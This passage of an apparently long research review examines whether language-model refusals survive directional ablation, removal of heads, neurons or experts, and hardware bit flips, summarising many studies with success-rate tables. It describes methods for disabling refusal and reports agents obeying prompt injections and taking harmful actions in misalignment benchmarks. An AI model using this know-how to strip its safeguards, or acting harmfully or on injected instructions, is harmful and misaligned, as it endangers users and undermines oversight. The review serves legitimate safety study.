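| Refusal needs both A and B | Answers | Answers | Answers | No |
| Refusal needs A, and B only helps | Answers | Refuses | Answers | No |

Finding the two directions does not distinguish between these cases, and neither does showing that adding either one causes refusal. Coalson and Hong's argument that current models fail open depends on the same distinction.

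Work on weights has the same gap. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026) compares two ways of picking the 1% of weights that matter most. The two selections overlapped by only 3% to 6% in four models, yet editing either was enough to install refusal. The paper calls this redundancy, which is accurate in a structural sense. But the result shows that refusal can be created in many ways, not that it survives when one of them is removed, which would need a separate experiment.

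That experiment would have to match the top row of the table. The model should keep refusing, in coherent text, when either A or B is removed alone, and stop refusing when both are removed. Without that last result, refusal might have survived the single removals only because A and B were irrelevant to it.

Even this would show only that refusals survive the loss of the directions tested. Claiming that they survive the loss of *any* one direction requires a thorough search for the direction whose removal weakens them most.

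### Eleven kinds of refusal

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, show how misleading a weaker search can be. A model may decline a request because it is dangerous, is incomplete, needs an ability the model lacks, or assumes that the model has a body. Joad and colleagues found a separate direction for each of 11 such categories in three models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The directions were clearly different. In Gemma 2 9B, the typical cosine between two of them was 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were close to perpendicular.

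Which direction was added made little difference to whether the model refused, but it changed the style of the refusal. In Gemma, adding any of the 11 directions raised the refusal rate above 90% for both harmful and harmless requests. One direction produced refusals stressing that the model isn't human, another produced terse statements of confusion, and others produced moral judgments or professional disclaimers.

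Removing the directions is the more useful test here. Joad and colleagues counted how many harmful requests each model stopped refusing after each removal. They also tried a twelfth direction, based on a mixture of all 11 categories.

| Direction removed | Qwen 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least damaging category | 0.9% | 14.1% | 0.0% |
| Median category | 6.5% | 19.5% | 1.3% |
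| Most damaging category | 73.5% | 39.1% | 14.1% |
| Mixture of all categories | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

In Gemma, removing any one of the 11 category directions ended at most 14% of refusals, while removing the mixture, which is also a single direction, ended 81%. Someone who tested only the category directions might have concluded that the model had excellent backups.

The percentages depend heavily on which requests are tested. Joad and colleagues also report that removing the general safety direction made refusals collapse on several individual sets of safety requests, but removing it ended only 2% to 14% of refusals on the pooled set in the table.

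They attribute the mixture's success to a shared core of features. They used *sparse autoencoders*, separate networks trained to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few features drawn from a very large set. In Gemma and Llama, a small group of features was active across many kinds of refusal, while many others were specific to particular topics or styles. The mixed direction probably captures the shared core, which may also explain how 11 directions can look distinct and still have a common point of failure.

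Other researchers have also been careful about inferring causes from geometry. *Refusal Is Complicated As Hell*, a forum update on experiments with models of about 9 billion weights, reports two nearly perpendicular directions for two categories of harm, but no proof yet that they have separate causes.

### Models that keep refusing

The best evidence for sturdier refusals comes from newer models. In *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, Winninger (2026) removed one, three or five directions from Alibaba's Qwen3 models, which reason at length before they answer, and from the older Qwen2.5 7B, which doesn't. The table gives the share of harmful requests that led to harmful answers.

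| Model | None removed | One | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1% | 77% | 75% | 96% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 20% | 73% | 72% | 94% |
| Qwen3 4B | 2% | 52% | 83% | 92% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0% | 20% | 62% | 73% |
| Qwen3 14B | 0% | 6% | 17% | 19% |

Winninger also tried three other ways of finding directions. The most damaging single direction from any of them raised attack success to 23% in the 8B model and 6% in the 14B model, so the result does not seem to come from one poor search method.

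Winninger suggests that larger models spread refusal over more dimensions. Results within the Qwen3 family are consistent with this, but size can't be the only factor. Qwen2.5 7B is nearly as large as Qwen3 8B, yet its refusals were far easier to disable with one direction. Arditi and colleagues got harmful answers to 78% of HarmBench requests from an older Qwen with 72 billion weights. The newer models' training or their long reasoning may matter more, but these experiments don't separate the two.

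Repetition in the training data may also explain why refusal is concentrated in one direction. In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Labunets (2026) traced this concentration in a small OLMo-2 model to training refusals that repeatedly opened the same way, and found evidence that more varied openings make refusal harder to remove.

I hesitate to call Qwen3 14B robust on this evidence. The test counted harmful answers, not refusals, so a damaged model that rambled would also have scored low. The 14B model's MMLU score did fall after the ablations, for reasons Winninger could not explain. The two AI judges agreed only 84% of the time, and all the models ran in a compressed form. The 8B model mostly withstood the removal of one direction but not of three, and someone who can remove one can remove three with little more effort.

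Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, ran a similar comparison across model families and checked for incoherent answers. Removing one direction lowered the refusal rate from 57.5% to zero in OLMo-3 7B and from 100% to zero in Qwen2.5 7B. In Llama-3.1 8B, the rate fell only from 90% to 47.5%.

In GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, removing one of three candidate directions ended 4% of refusals, and removing another ended none. Removing the third ended 88%, but only by making the model incoherent.

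Of the models covered here, GPT-OSS comes closest to having no single direction that its refusals depend on. But the test covered only three candidate directions, and Joad and colleagues' Gemma would have passed a test with 11. A model that passes this test can still be easy to persuade. When Reblitz-Richardson started GPT-OSS's reasoning with an argument that the request was innocent, the model complied with 6 of 10 harmful requests it had been refusing, and with 5 of 10 in a repeat.

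Half of Llama's refusals may have survived Reblitz-Richardson's experiment because the ablation was milder, rather than because Llama's refusals are harder to remove. The edit changed a single layer, whereas Arditi and colleagues removed the direction throughout the model. When a July 2026 replication removed it throughout Llama-3.1-8B, the attack succeeded on 97 of 100 harmful requests. In OLMo-3, Reblitz-Richardson found that the type of ablation could reverse the result. When the direction was subtracted from one layer's output instead of edited out of the weights, the model switched from refusing to complying on 17 of 100 requests and from complying to refusing on 33.

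The Llama replication also tested whether the layers back each other up. Removing a different direction from each of the 32 layers again succeeded 97% of the time, and sparing the layer whose direction had worked best changed almost nothing (98%). The spared layer therefore could not keep the model refusing on its own. This result doesn't support the write-up's conclusion that refusal is redundant across layers and that no single layer is necessary. To show that the spared layer isn't necessary, one would have to remove the direction from that layer alone and find that the refusals survive.

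### Features that switch on when others are lost

There is evidence of actual backups at the finer level of individual features. Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, used sparse autoencoders to split refusal in Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B into these features. For each of 861 harmful requests, they looked for a set of features whose removal would make the model answer. They succeeded for about 70% of the requests in Llama and 33% in Gemma. Removing the same number of randomly chosen active features made Llama answer none of the requests and Gemma five.

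Many of the features in these sets, 77 of Llama's 110 and 1,656 of Gemma's 2,538, were inactive to begin with. Removing them still mattered. When Prakash and colleagues removed only the active features, the number of successful attacks fell from about 600 to 372 in Llama and from about 280 to 103 in Gemma. They attribute this to "hydra" features, named after the monster that grew new heads, which are dormant until the active features are removed and then switch on and keep the refusal going.

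This is functional redundancy, at least for some requests, because another part of the mechanism takes over when one part is removed. It is less clear what the dormant features do. In Llama, 74% of them switched on after the ablation, nearly all on the marker at the start of the text. Automated descriptions linked about 31% of them to punctuation or programming. Strengthening the dormant features in Gemma made it warn that meditation was harmful and, at higher strengths, refuse to discuss it. In Llama, strengthening them mostly produced scattered instances of the word "no". The features are also somewhat unstable, since two autoencoders trained on the same data may share only about 30% of their features.

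Removing the refusal direction throughout Llama-3.1 8B ends nearly all its refusals, so these backups evidently do not protect the model against that loss. The most likely reason is that the backups all depend on that direction. Prakash and colleagues began their search with features that line up with the refusal direction, and many features can cover for one another while still relying on the same direction to have their effect. Removing it would therefore disable them all.

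### Hardware faults and closed models

In a space with thousands of dimensions, accidental damage would rarely line up with a refusal direction. Reblitz-Richardson gives an expected cosine of 0.012 between two unrelated directions in OLMo-3, so a random disturbance would typically have only about 1% of its length along any given direction. Winninger removed up to ten random directions from Qwen3 8B and 14B and saw no change in their refusals, but attack success on the smallest model rose from 22% to 45%.

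This does not show that hardware faults are harmless. Removing a random direction takes only a little away from each activation. A flipped bit can turn a small weight into an enormous one, and the error can then spread through every later layer, even if it didn't start near the refusal direction. Losing an attention head or an expert may affect many directions at once, because a single one can write to all of them. Directional ablation therefore can't be used to predict the effect of a flipped bit or a lost component.

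The experiments also provide little evidence about the strongest commercial models. Directional ablation requires access to a model's activations or weights, so outside researchers have used open-weight models, most of them with fewer than 15 billion weights. Arditi and colleagues warn that their finding may not carry over to proprietary or larger models. Companies could run the same tests on their own models, but their customers lack the access needed to run them or to remove a direction. If a closed model's refusals depended on a single direction, that would mainly be a danger if somebody stole the weights or an internal change happened to damage that direction.

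## Experiments that switch off attention heads, neurons, layers and experts

The parts of a network that break, or that an engineer removes, are components such as neurons, attention heads and experts, rather than refusal directions, which people delete only on purpose. Researchers have switched off all of these components to see whether refusal survives, and their results seem to conflict. Some models lose many of their refusals when a fraction of a percent of their parts are removed, while others lose almost none after the removal of the 20 heads that looked most important.

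Differences in method explain much of the conflict. So does the fact that later parts of a language model sometimes make up for a missing one, which makes all such experiments hard to interpret.

### How later layers compensate

Researchers first found this *self-repair* in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, using sentences that the model has to complete with the right name. A few heads copy the name to the output, and switching them off made backup heads do more of the copying. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the repair to two other heads, which normally lower the name's score but lower it less when the copying heads are off.

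In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied whole layers in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind. They gave it the beginnings of factual statements, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played, and looked at the predicted word's *logit*, the raw score that the model converts into a probability.

They first ran the intact model and calculated how much each layer's output added directly to that logit. They then replaced the output of one attention layer with what the same layer had produced for an unrelated prompt. The replacement values looked normal but contained nothing useful about Wagner. Finally, they recalculated the contribution of every later layer.

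When they did this to attention layer 18, the contribution of attention layer 20 rose substantially, while the other attention layers barely changed. Several MLP layers that had been pushing the word's score down now did so less. For most prompts and layers, losing a layer lowered the score by less than that layer's direct contribution, even though later layers also lost an input. Training had not involved switching parts off at random, a common technique that would have been an obvious explanation for the repair.

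Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the effect for single heads on ordinary text, in models of several families and sizes. They defined it as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE},$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct word's score and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's own direct contribution. Suppose a head contributes 0.5 and its removal lowers the score by only 0.2. The self-repair is then $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$. Many heads in later layers showed some repair, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from one word to the next. Sometimes it overshot, and the correct word scored higher without the head.

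Part of this repair, possibly 30%, involves no backup at all. Before computing the scores, the model divides the final activation by a measure of its size. Removing a head tends to shrink the activation, so the division leaves everything else larger. If $S$ is the size before the removal and $S'$ the size after it,

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}.$$

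If the score is 10, the head contributes 0.5 and the ratio is 1.02, switching off the head lowers the score by 0.31 instead of 0.5, although no other part has changed what it does. This rescaling could not preserve a refusal if the remaining parts pushed the model towards answering, because it would amplify that push too.

Neither study tested refusal. Their scores also don't translate directly into refusals, because a model either begins to refuse or doesn't. For example, if a head adds 3 to the score for refusing and later layers replace half of this when the head is lost, the score falls by 1.5. The model still refuses if refusing was ahead of answering by 2, but it answers if refusing was ahead by only 1.

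### Looking for self-repair in refusal

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, searched ten vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, for neurons that help the models refuse harmful text requests. They replaced a candidate neuron's activity with its average on harmless requests, and kept the neuron if this lowered the probability of a refusal clearly more than the same change to control neurons did. They then silenced all the neurons they had found and searched again, for up to three rounds, in case self-repair involved backup neurons that do nothing until the main ones are gone.

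The search found between 48 and 130 neurons per model, less than 0.01% of the total. Silencing them all lowered the refusal rate by 9 to 33 percentage points. In another test, the same models refused between 79% and nearly 100% of harmful text requests, so most refusals probably survived. For harmful images, the search found at most nine neurons in any model, and silencing them had no consistent effect.

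A neuron found only in a later round isn't necessarily a backup. The causal test covered a limited number of candidates each time, so the first round may not have tested some neurons. Showing self-repair would require comparing a neuron's effect before and after removing the others. Prakash and colleagues still provide more direct evidence. When they removed active features, dormant ones switched on, but these features are combinations of many neurons.

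### Evidence that a few parts matter a great deal

*SAFEX* (2025) reports tests on four mixture-of-experts models. The researchers looked for experts that were often active on plain harmful requests but not on jailbreak versions of the same requests, reasoning that these experts help produce the refusal. They then disabled these experts.

| Model | Experts switched off | Refusal rate before | Refusal rate after |
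|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 12 | 93.6% | 71.6% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 5 | 87.4% | 65.0% |
| DeepSeek-MoE 16B | 5 | 85.2% | 64.4% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 2 | 70.8% | 51.2% |

The paper reports a 22% drop for Qwen3, meaning 22 percentage points, or 23.5% of the original refusals. That is a large effect for 12 experts out of 6,144, but the model kept more than three-quarters of its refusals.

*From Detection to Refusal* (2026) reports larger effects from removing heads and neurons. Removing the top-ranked 1% of what it identifies as the safety circuit cut Llama 3's safety rate from 75% to 2%, but Llama 2's only from 54% to 40%. The paper concludes that these parts are not redundant. However, the researchers measured safety under an automated prompt attack. Such an attack may leave a model so close to answering that a small further loss makes it comply, and the same loss might weaken its refusals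 of plain requests much less.

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) also reports that a model can stop refusing when it loses a small subset of its heads. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) describes the reverse experiment, in which researchers copied neuron activity from a safety-trained model into a version without that training. Copying the activity of about 20,000 neurons, 3% to 6% of the total, recovered over 90% of the safety improvement, while copying that of as many random neurons from the same layers had no effect. The chosen neurons are therefore sufficient for most of the improvement, though they may not be necessary.

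*When Thinking Backfires* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) studied the reasoning model Qwen3-4B with its step-by-step reasoning turned off. It found heads that draw heavily on the empty space where the reasoning would have been. Removing these heads weakened the signs of refusal more than removing random heads did. The study measured those signs with a probe on the model's activations, which is weaker evidence than a count of actual refusals.

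Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, found attention heads that suppress refusal. In several poorly aligned reasoning models, the internal signs of refusal stayed strong during the reasoning and dropped sharply just before the answer began. Switching off 3% of the heads, chosen because they contributed to this drop, brought attack success below 10%. Two of the models had started at 31% and 32% on JailbreakBench. Losing a part can therefore make a model safer, although some of this improvement might not come from refusals. Yin and colleagues treat the refusal rate as 100% minus attack success, which would count gibberish as a refusal. They kept the removals small because larger ones can make the text incoherent.

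### Evidence that refusal is spread out

In *Attention Is Where You Attack* (2026), switching off up to 20 top-ranked safety heads in each of three models reversed at most one of that model's 39 to 50 refusals.

*Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (Elluru, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compared important components with random ones in LLaVA-v1.6-13B, a model that accepts images. The researchers ranked components by how much the model's tendency to refuse changed when they replaced a component's activity with its activity from a matching harmless request. They then deleted half the weights in the top 30 components.

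| Components pruned | Genuine refusals | Incoherent replies | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0% | 0.0% | 61.0% |
| 30 "safety-critical" | 32.5% | 2.1% | 65.4% |
| 30 random (ten trials) | 32.6% | 2.2% | 65.2% |
| The other 51 | 27.7% | 12.6% | 59.7% |
| Top-ranked component only | 35.8% | 1.0% | 63.2% |

The supposedly critical components mattered no more than random ones, and Elluru and colleagues conclude that refusal depends on a distributed pathway through the middle layers. The result is weaker than it looks, partly because they thinned the 30 components rather than removing them, using a method that keeps the weights a model relies on most. The components are also large, mostly entire attention or MLP blocks, and there are only 81 of them, so a random set of 30 drawn from all 81 would contain about 11 of the "critical" ones. The model also refused only 39% of harmful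 requests before the thinning, so its refusal rate had little room to fall.

Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026), in *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, suppressed refusal in three models by subtracting a refusal direction computed from either a whole layer or the outputs of a single expert. A single expert's direction achieved 78% of the whole-layer effect on average when they used it where it worked best in the model, but 54% when they used it where the whole-layer direction worked best. They attribute the gap to refusal signal that bypasses the experts, since a layer's running total also includes the output of attention and earlier layers.

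When Marbut and colleagues added a system prompt about safety, the methods tied to that one place achieved 46% of the whole-layer effect, compared with 76% without a prompt. They suggest that attention carries the refusals that a system prompt produces, while the experts store what the model learned in training. They haven't yet isolated attention to test this.

All of this is consistent with *SAFEX*. If some of the signal bypasses the experts, switching off 12 of them could end a quarter of the refusals and leave the rest.

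### Two heads that hide each other

Self-repair can make the same model look concentrated in one experiment and spread out in another. Take a toy model that refuses whenever its refusal score reaches 1. Head A normally adds $a = 1$. Head B, in a later layer, adds whatever is missing:

$$b = \max(0,\, 1 - a).$$

| Switched off | A adds | B adds | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 0 | 1 | Refuses |
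| A | 0 | 1 | 1 | Refuses |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | Refuses |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 | Answers |

Suppose refusal depends on two attention heads, A and B, and B normally contributes nothing but takes over when A is removed. The model stops refusing only if both are removed, so an experiment that removes one head at a time would wrongly suggest that neither matters. A list of the "top 20 heads", ranked by their normal contribution, could include A but miss B, and the model would still refuse after losing all 20.

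The last row of the table is the hardest to obtain in a real model. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) tested one model and found that no single attention head or layer was necessary for refusal. Broader removals that ended refusal left the model producing only gibberish. Testing each part alone can establish a fault tolerance of degree 1, but degree 2 requires testing pairs, which soon takes a lot of computation. The model in that paper has 336 heads, which form 56,280 pairs, and Qwen3-30B-A3B has nearly 19 million pairs of experts. There are far too many larger groups for any experiment to test them all.

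Li and colleagues searched in rounds, which avoids testing every combination. This method would fail in the toy model because it keeps a neuron only if changing it alone lowers the chance of refusal, and a perfect backup would hide head A's effect from the first round. The method can work only when repair is partial. Rushing and Nanda found that repair is usually partial, at least for ordinary text.

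### What replaces the missing part

The simplest way to switch off a part is to set its output to zero, but the part may never normally output zero. If a neuron averages 5 on harmless requests and 7 on harmful ones, setting it to zero on a harmful request removes about 7 units, though only 2 of them distinguish harm. The next layer may rely on the other 5 for ordinary processing. Replacing the neuron's activity with its harmless average, as Li and colleagues did, removes only the 2. Rushing and Nanda examined one head where zeroing could raise the correct word's score even when the head was helping to predict that word, purely because of the rescaling step.

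When *SAFEX* blocked an expert, the model sent the token to the best of the remaining experts instead. These substitutes may have helped preserve the refusals that survived. A fault that left the expert in use but made it output zeros or nonsense could therefore do more damage.

Replacing a part's activity is better for testing whether refusal depends on the information the part carries, but setting that activity to zero may be closer to what happens when a part stops working.

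### Choosing the parts and the controls

A part that is active during refusals may not cause them. *Tripwire* (2026) warns that the usual methods for finding safety neurons can pick out neurons that are only correlated with the safety judgment, or that matter for everything the model does.

Marbut and colleagues tested this for experts. They identified "safety experts" by how much more often the model used them for harmful requests than for harmless ones, then compared directions from these experts with directions from randomly chosen experts. In GPT-OSS-20B, attacks using the safety experts' directions succeeded more often. Without a system prompt, their average success rate was 32%, compared with 12% for the random experts' directions. The safety experts' directions did no better than the random ones in OLMoE or Mixtral. When Mixtral was given a brief instruction to refuse, attack success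 averaged 4% with the safety experts' directions and 21% with the random ones.

One likely reason is that the researchers counted only the top-ranked expert for each token. GPT-OSS uses four experts per token, and the first has only 1.1 times the weight of the fourth. Small changes in the selection rule can also change the result a lot. *SAFEX*'s main method chose experts that stayed highly active across repeated samples of requests. Without that step, the method selected 15 experts rather than 12, but switching them off lowered Qwen3's refusal rate by 7 percentage points instead of 22.

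*SAFEX* compared against random experts when testing which experts detect harm, but not when switching experts off. Switching off 12 random experts would probably do little, because Qwen3 uses only 8 of the 128 experts in each layer for any one token, so most of the 12 would be idle. A better control would be 12 experts that are used as often as the chosen ones but have no apparent link to refusal. Random neurons should also be matched for activity. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* matched them to the chosen neurons by layer, but they may not have been as active.

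Selecting parts by their measured effect is better than relying on correlation, but it doesn't guarantee that removing them will greatly reduce refusals. Elluru and colleagues' top-ranked component had the largest effect on the tendency to refuse when they changed its activity. Pruning that component alone, which is a different intervention from changing its activity, left 35.8% genuine refusals, close to the original 39%.

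### Damage that looks like lost refusal

Even a good comparison with randomly chosen parts doesn't show that a part is specific to refusal. When Yan and colleagues set a group of safety-critical neurons to zero, harmful answers rose by an average of 13.3%, apparently in percentage points, while zeroing random neurons lowered them by 2.2%. But accuracy in mathematics also fell, by 18.2% with the safety-critical neurons zeroed and by 7.3% with random ones zeroed. The safety-critical neurons clearly matter for refusal, but they seem to matter for mathematics too. *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (2025) reports a similar overlap between heads involved in refusal and heads involved in hallucination (making up facts), and harmful answers increased when the researchers suppressed the shared heads.

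Coalson and Hong removed different numbers of safety neurons and plotted attack success against the loss of accuracy. In Llama 3 8B, the most robust of the unmodified models they tested, attack success reached 88% when accuracy had fallen by only 13%, so refusal was failing well before the model as a whole. Measurements at only one level of damage could easily have failed to show this.

Results also depend on what counts as refusal. *Perturbation Probing* (2026) reports that about 50 neurons controlled a model's stock refusal. After the researchers removed them, the model often still warned that a request was harmful, and it continued to do so when they removed 500. Removing the 50 turned 18% of responses into hedged replies that neither clearly refused nor clearly complied. The wording of a refusal may therefore depend on very few neurons, while the recognition of harm may be spread across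 many. In such a model, a test that searches for a list of stock phrases would overstate the loss of refusal.

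## Random hardware faults injected into running models

Unlike an ablation, a hardware fault damages a part of the model that nobody chose. Several teams have imitated such faults by flipping bits at random in running models. Most measured accuracy on tasks such as arithmetic and coding, and one looked at whether AI agents became easier to hijack or took more harmful actions, but none counted refusals.

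### What a flipped bit does to a weight

Many models store each weight as 16 bits, each a 0 or a 1. In a common format called bfloat16, the first bit gives the sign $s$, the next eight give an exponent $e$, and the last seven give a fraction $f$:

$$w = (-1)^s \times \left(1 + \frac{f}{128}\right) \times 2^{\,e-127}.$$

For a weight of 0.15625, $e$ is 124 and $f$ is 32. The effect of a flip depends on which bit it hits:

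| Bit flipped | Stored bits | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 01111100 0100000 | 0.15625 |
| Lowest fraction bit | 0 01111100 0100001 | 0.15723 |
| Sign bit | 1 01111100 0100000 | −0.15625 |
| Highest exponent bit | 0 11111100 0100000 | about 5.3 × 10³⁷ |

Flipping the lowest bit changes the weight by 0.6%, only twice the largest error that rounding could have introduced when the weight was stored. Flipping the highest exponent bit multiplies the weight by 2¹²⁸, and the result can dominate everything the model computes from it. In *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026) traced one wrong output to a similar flip, which turned an intermediate value of about 0.2 into 6.8 × 10³⁷.

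The damage also depends on the number format. In float16, which has a five-bit exponent, the same flip would turn 0.15625 into 10,240. In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) found that models recover better from flips in float16 than in bfloat16, and best from flips in quantized integers, which have no exponent. In their tests, Microsoft's small Phi-3.5 model scored 84% on a set of yes-or-no questions without faults. Flipping the highest exponent bit in its float16 activations cut its accuracy to 63%, while flipping other bits left it at 80% or more.

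### What error-correcting memory catches

Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most large models, usually have *error-correcting memory*, which stores extra check bits alongside the data. NVIDIA's *DRAM Error-Correcting Code Memory on the Platform* describes a version that uses 10 check bits for every 256 bits of data and can correct one flipped bit and detect two. Such memory would normally correct any of the single flips in the table before the model used the weight, so some researchers flip two bits in the same weight instead.

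Error-correcting memory can detect two flipped bits in a word but can't correct them. Oles, Schmedding and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding GPU Memory Corruption at Extreme Scale*, counted 295 of these double-bit errors over about two and a half years on the Summit supercomputer, which has nearly 28,000 GPUs. Such errors always end the job, so a model running on that memory would stop answering altogether.

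A two-bit fault that leaves the model running is therefore realistic mainly where this protection is missing or switched off. Huang and colleagues note that some GPUs and some on-chip memory lack full protection. Larger errors can also get past the protection, because three flipped bits can produce the same check pattern as one. *Characterizing and Mitigating Soft Errors in GPU DRAM* reports that multi-bit errors are becoming relatively more common and that the standard code leaves some risk of silent corruption.

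Many silent errors start outside memory. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 23 GPUs from ByteDance's training clusters that sometimes computed wrong results without warning. Memory error counts did not indicate which GPUs were defective. Testing before deployment had caught only a quarter of the cases, and 40% appeared after about a year of use.

Such faults are rare. Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, detected 18 incidents in 35 million GPU-hours of training and traced them to 13 faulty GPUs. At that rate, a single GPU would have an incident about every 220 years, but a cluster of 10,000 would have one about every eight days. The rate could differ for models answering users.

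In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated permanent faults in a GPU's circuits and found that about half of the corrupted values had become zero. Of the rest, fewer than 40% had a single flipped bit, and exponent bits flipped least often. A fault in the control circuits often corrupted 20% to 75% of one processing unit's output. Flipping two random bits in one weight corrupts too few values and hits the exponent too often to mimic these faults, so it could understate or overstate the danger.

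### Masked faults, crashes and silent errors

A fault can crash the program, change the output without raising an error, or leave the output unchanged, in which case it is called *masked*. Chai and colleagues flipped bits in the GPU's working registers while running six small models, the largest with 3.2 billion weights. With one flip per run, an average of 78% of faults were masked. With eight flips, 14% of runs finished with the correct output.

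Most of the failures were crashes. Flips in the lower bits crashed about 17% of runs and silently changed the output in fewer than 1%, but flips in the highest exponent bit caused silent errors in almost a quarter of runs for some models. Many of the crashes happened because a flip corrupted a memory address and sent the program to an invalid location. A corrupted weight would rarely cause such a crash, since programs don't normally use weights to calculate addresses.

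Only silent errors can remove a refusal, because a masked fault leaves the output unchanged and a crashed model gives no answer. But Chai and colleagues used harmless tasks, and a fault that doesn't change the answer to an arithmetic problem may still change the response to a harmful request. They also counted any changed token as a silent error, so a switch from "I can't" to "I cannot" would count the same as a switch from refusing to complying.

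Huang and colleagues measured accuracy instead. Phi-3.5 averaged 65.5% across 13 tasks without faults, 64.0% with one flipped bit in a weight and 61.9% with two. A mixture-of-experts version was less sensitive to corrupted weights, probably because many faults landed in experts the model wasn't using.

The timing of a fault also mattered. A momentary error while Phi-3.5 was computing the first token of its answer lowered its accuracy on the yes-or-no questions by almost five points. An error during later tokens had no effect, because the first token already contained the answer. Refusals may be vulnerable at the same moment, because safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a response, but none of these studies tested this.

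The number of flipped bits also affects how a model fails. Wen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors*, gave models mathematics and programming problems and found that a few flipped bits mostly produced fluent answers with faulty logic, while many produced gibberish. They give a typical error rate of $10^{-12}$ to $10^{-11}$ per bit for protected data-centre memory, which works out to between 0.1 and 1.3 flipped bits in an 8-billion-weight model stored at 16 bits per weight. Realistic faults would therefore tend to leave the model fluent, which is worse for safety than gibberish.

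### Faults in AI agents

The closest evidence on safety comes from an October 2026 study of agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. In *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026) ran agents 6,814 times on 218 tasks. More than 2,400 runs had no fault and more than 4,300 had one. For each faulted run, the researchers flipped two bits in one randomly chosen weight and left them flipped until the run ended.

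The tasks came from three benchmarks. In HomeBench, a model operates devices in a smart home. In AgentDojo, an agent does an ordinary task, but the material it reads contains hidden instructions from an attacker, a technique called *prompt injection*. In Agentic Misalignment, the model is in an invented situation where it could decide by itself to do something harmful. The main model was Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B, and the researchers also ran the two safety benchmarks on Qwen3.8-27B and IBM's Granite 4.1-30B.

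Most faults did little damage. Qwen3.6's accuracy on HomeBench fell from 75.6% to 71.4%. The most obvious failure was a "token storm", in which the model repeated one token until it reached its length limit. This happened in 1% to 11% of faulted AgentDojo runs, depending on the model, and no agent recovered from it. Agents sometimes recovered from a badly formed tool command by noticing that nothing had happened and trying again. A few faults were harder to spot because the agent carried on normally but got a number wrong or sent a message to the wrong place.

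The safety results were mixed:

| Measure | Model | Clean runs | Faulted runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection succeeded | Qwen3.6-27B | 32.7% | 32.5% |
| | Qwen3.8-27B | 2.6% | 3.0% |
| | Granite 4.1-30B | 51.3% | 49.7% |
| Model took harmful action | Qwen3.6-27B | 33.3% | 42.2% |
| | Qwen3.8-27B | 5.6% | 3.4% |
| | Granite 4.1-30B | 5.6% | 4.5% |

For prompt injection, Rubey and colleagues compared only pairs of runs in which the agent completed the user's task correctly both with and without the fault, so that a broken agent would not be counted as safe. The differences ranged from 0.2 to 1.6 points and went in both directions, so there is no sign that a typical fault makes a working agent easier to hijack. Resisting a hidden instruction also differs somewhat from refusing a user's harmful request, and a fault could affect one without the other.

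The rise in Qwen3.6's harmful actions looks more worrying but may be due to chance. Rubey and colleagues don't give the number of runs behind each percentage, but the percentages are consistent with 6 harmful actions in 18 clean runs and 38 in 90 faulted runs. If those counts are right, the 8.9-point rise has a margin of error of about 24 points, and two more harmful actions in the clean runs would have reversed it. The falls in the other two models are even weaker evidence, since a clean rate of 5.6% would be a single harmful action in 18 runs.

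These counts are inferred, and the study's general description of 8 to 13 clean runs per task suggests a larger sample. Even so, the paper reports no confidence intervals and does not show how much the harmful-action rate varies between sets of clean runs. Rubey and colleagues call for more rigorous statistics to separate the effects of faults from ordinary variation.

### One bad fault among thousands

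Rubey and colleagues also took a single fault that had led to a successful prompt injection, put it back into Qwen3.6 and ran the damaged model on all their AgentDojo cases. Attack success rose from 31% to 43%, while the share of user tasks completed went from 56% to 58%. On the cases set in the workplace chat program Slack, attack success rose from 57% to 92%.

This is the study's most important result on refusal, because the damaged model would have passed an ordinary check of whether it still worked. But the researchers chose the fault because it had already caused a failure, so the result doesn't show how common such faults are. The whole-number percentages suggest about 100 cases, and with that many, a 12-point rise is close to what chance could produce. The 35-point rise on Slack is harder to attribute to chance, although the researchers singled it out as especially large.

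Faults like this one could easily go unnoticed in the table's averages. Suppose one fault in a hundred made every prompt injection succeed and the other 99 had no effect. Qwen3.6's average attack success would rise only from 32.7% to 33.4%. Granite's average changed by more than that, and even its change is probably not meaningful.

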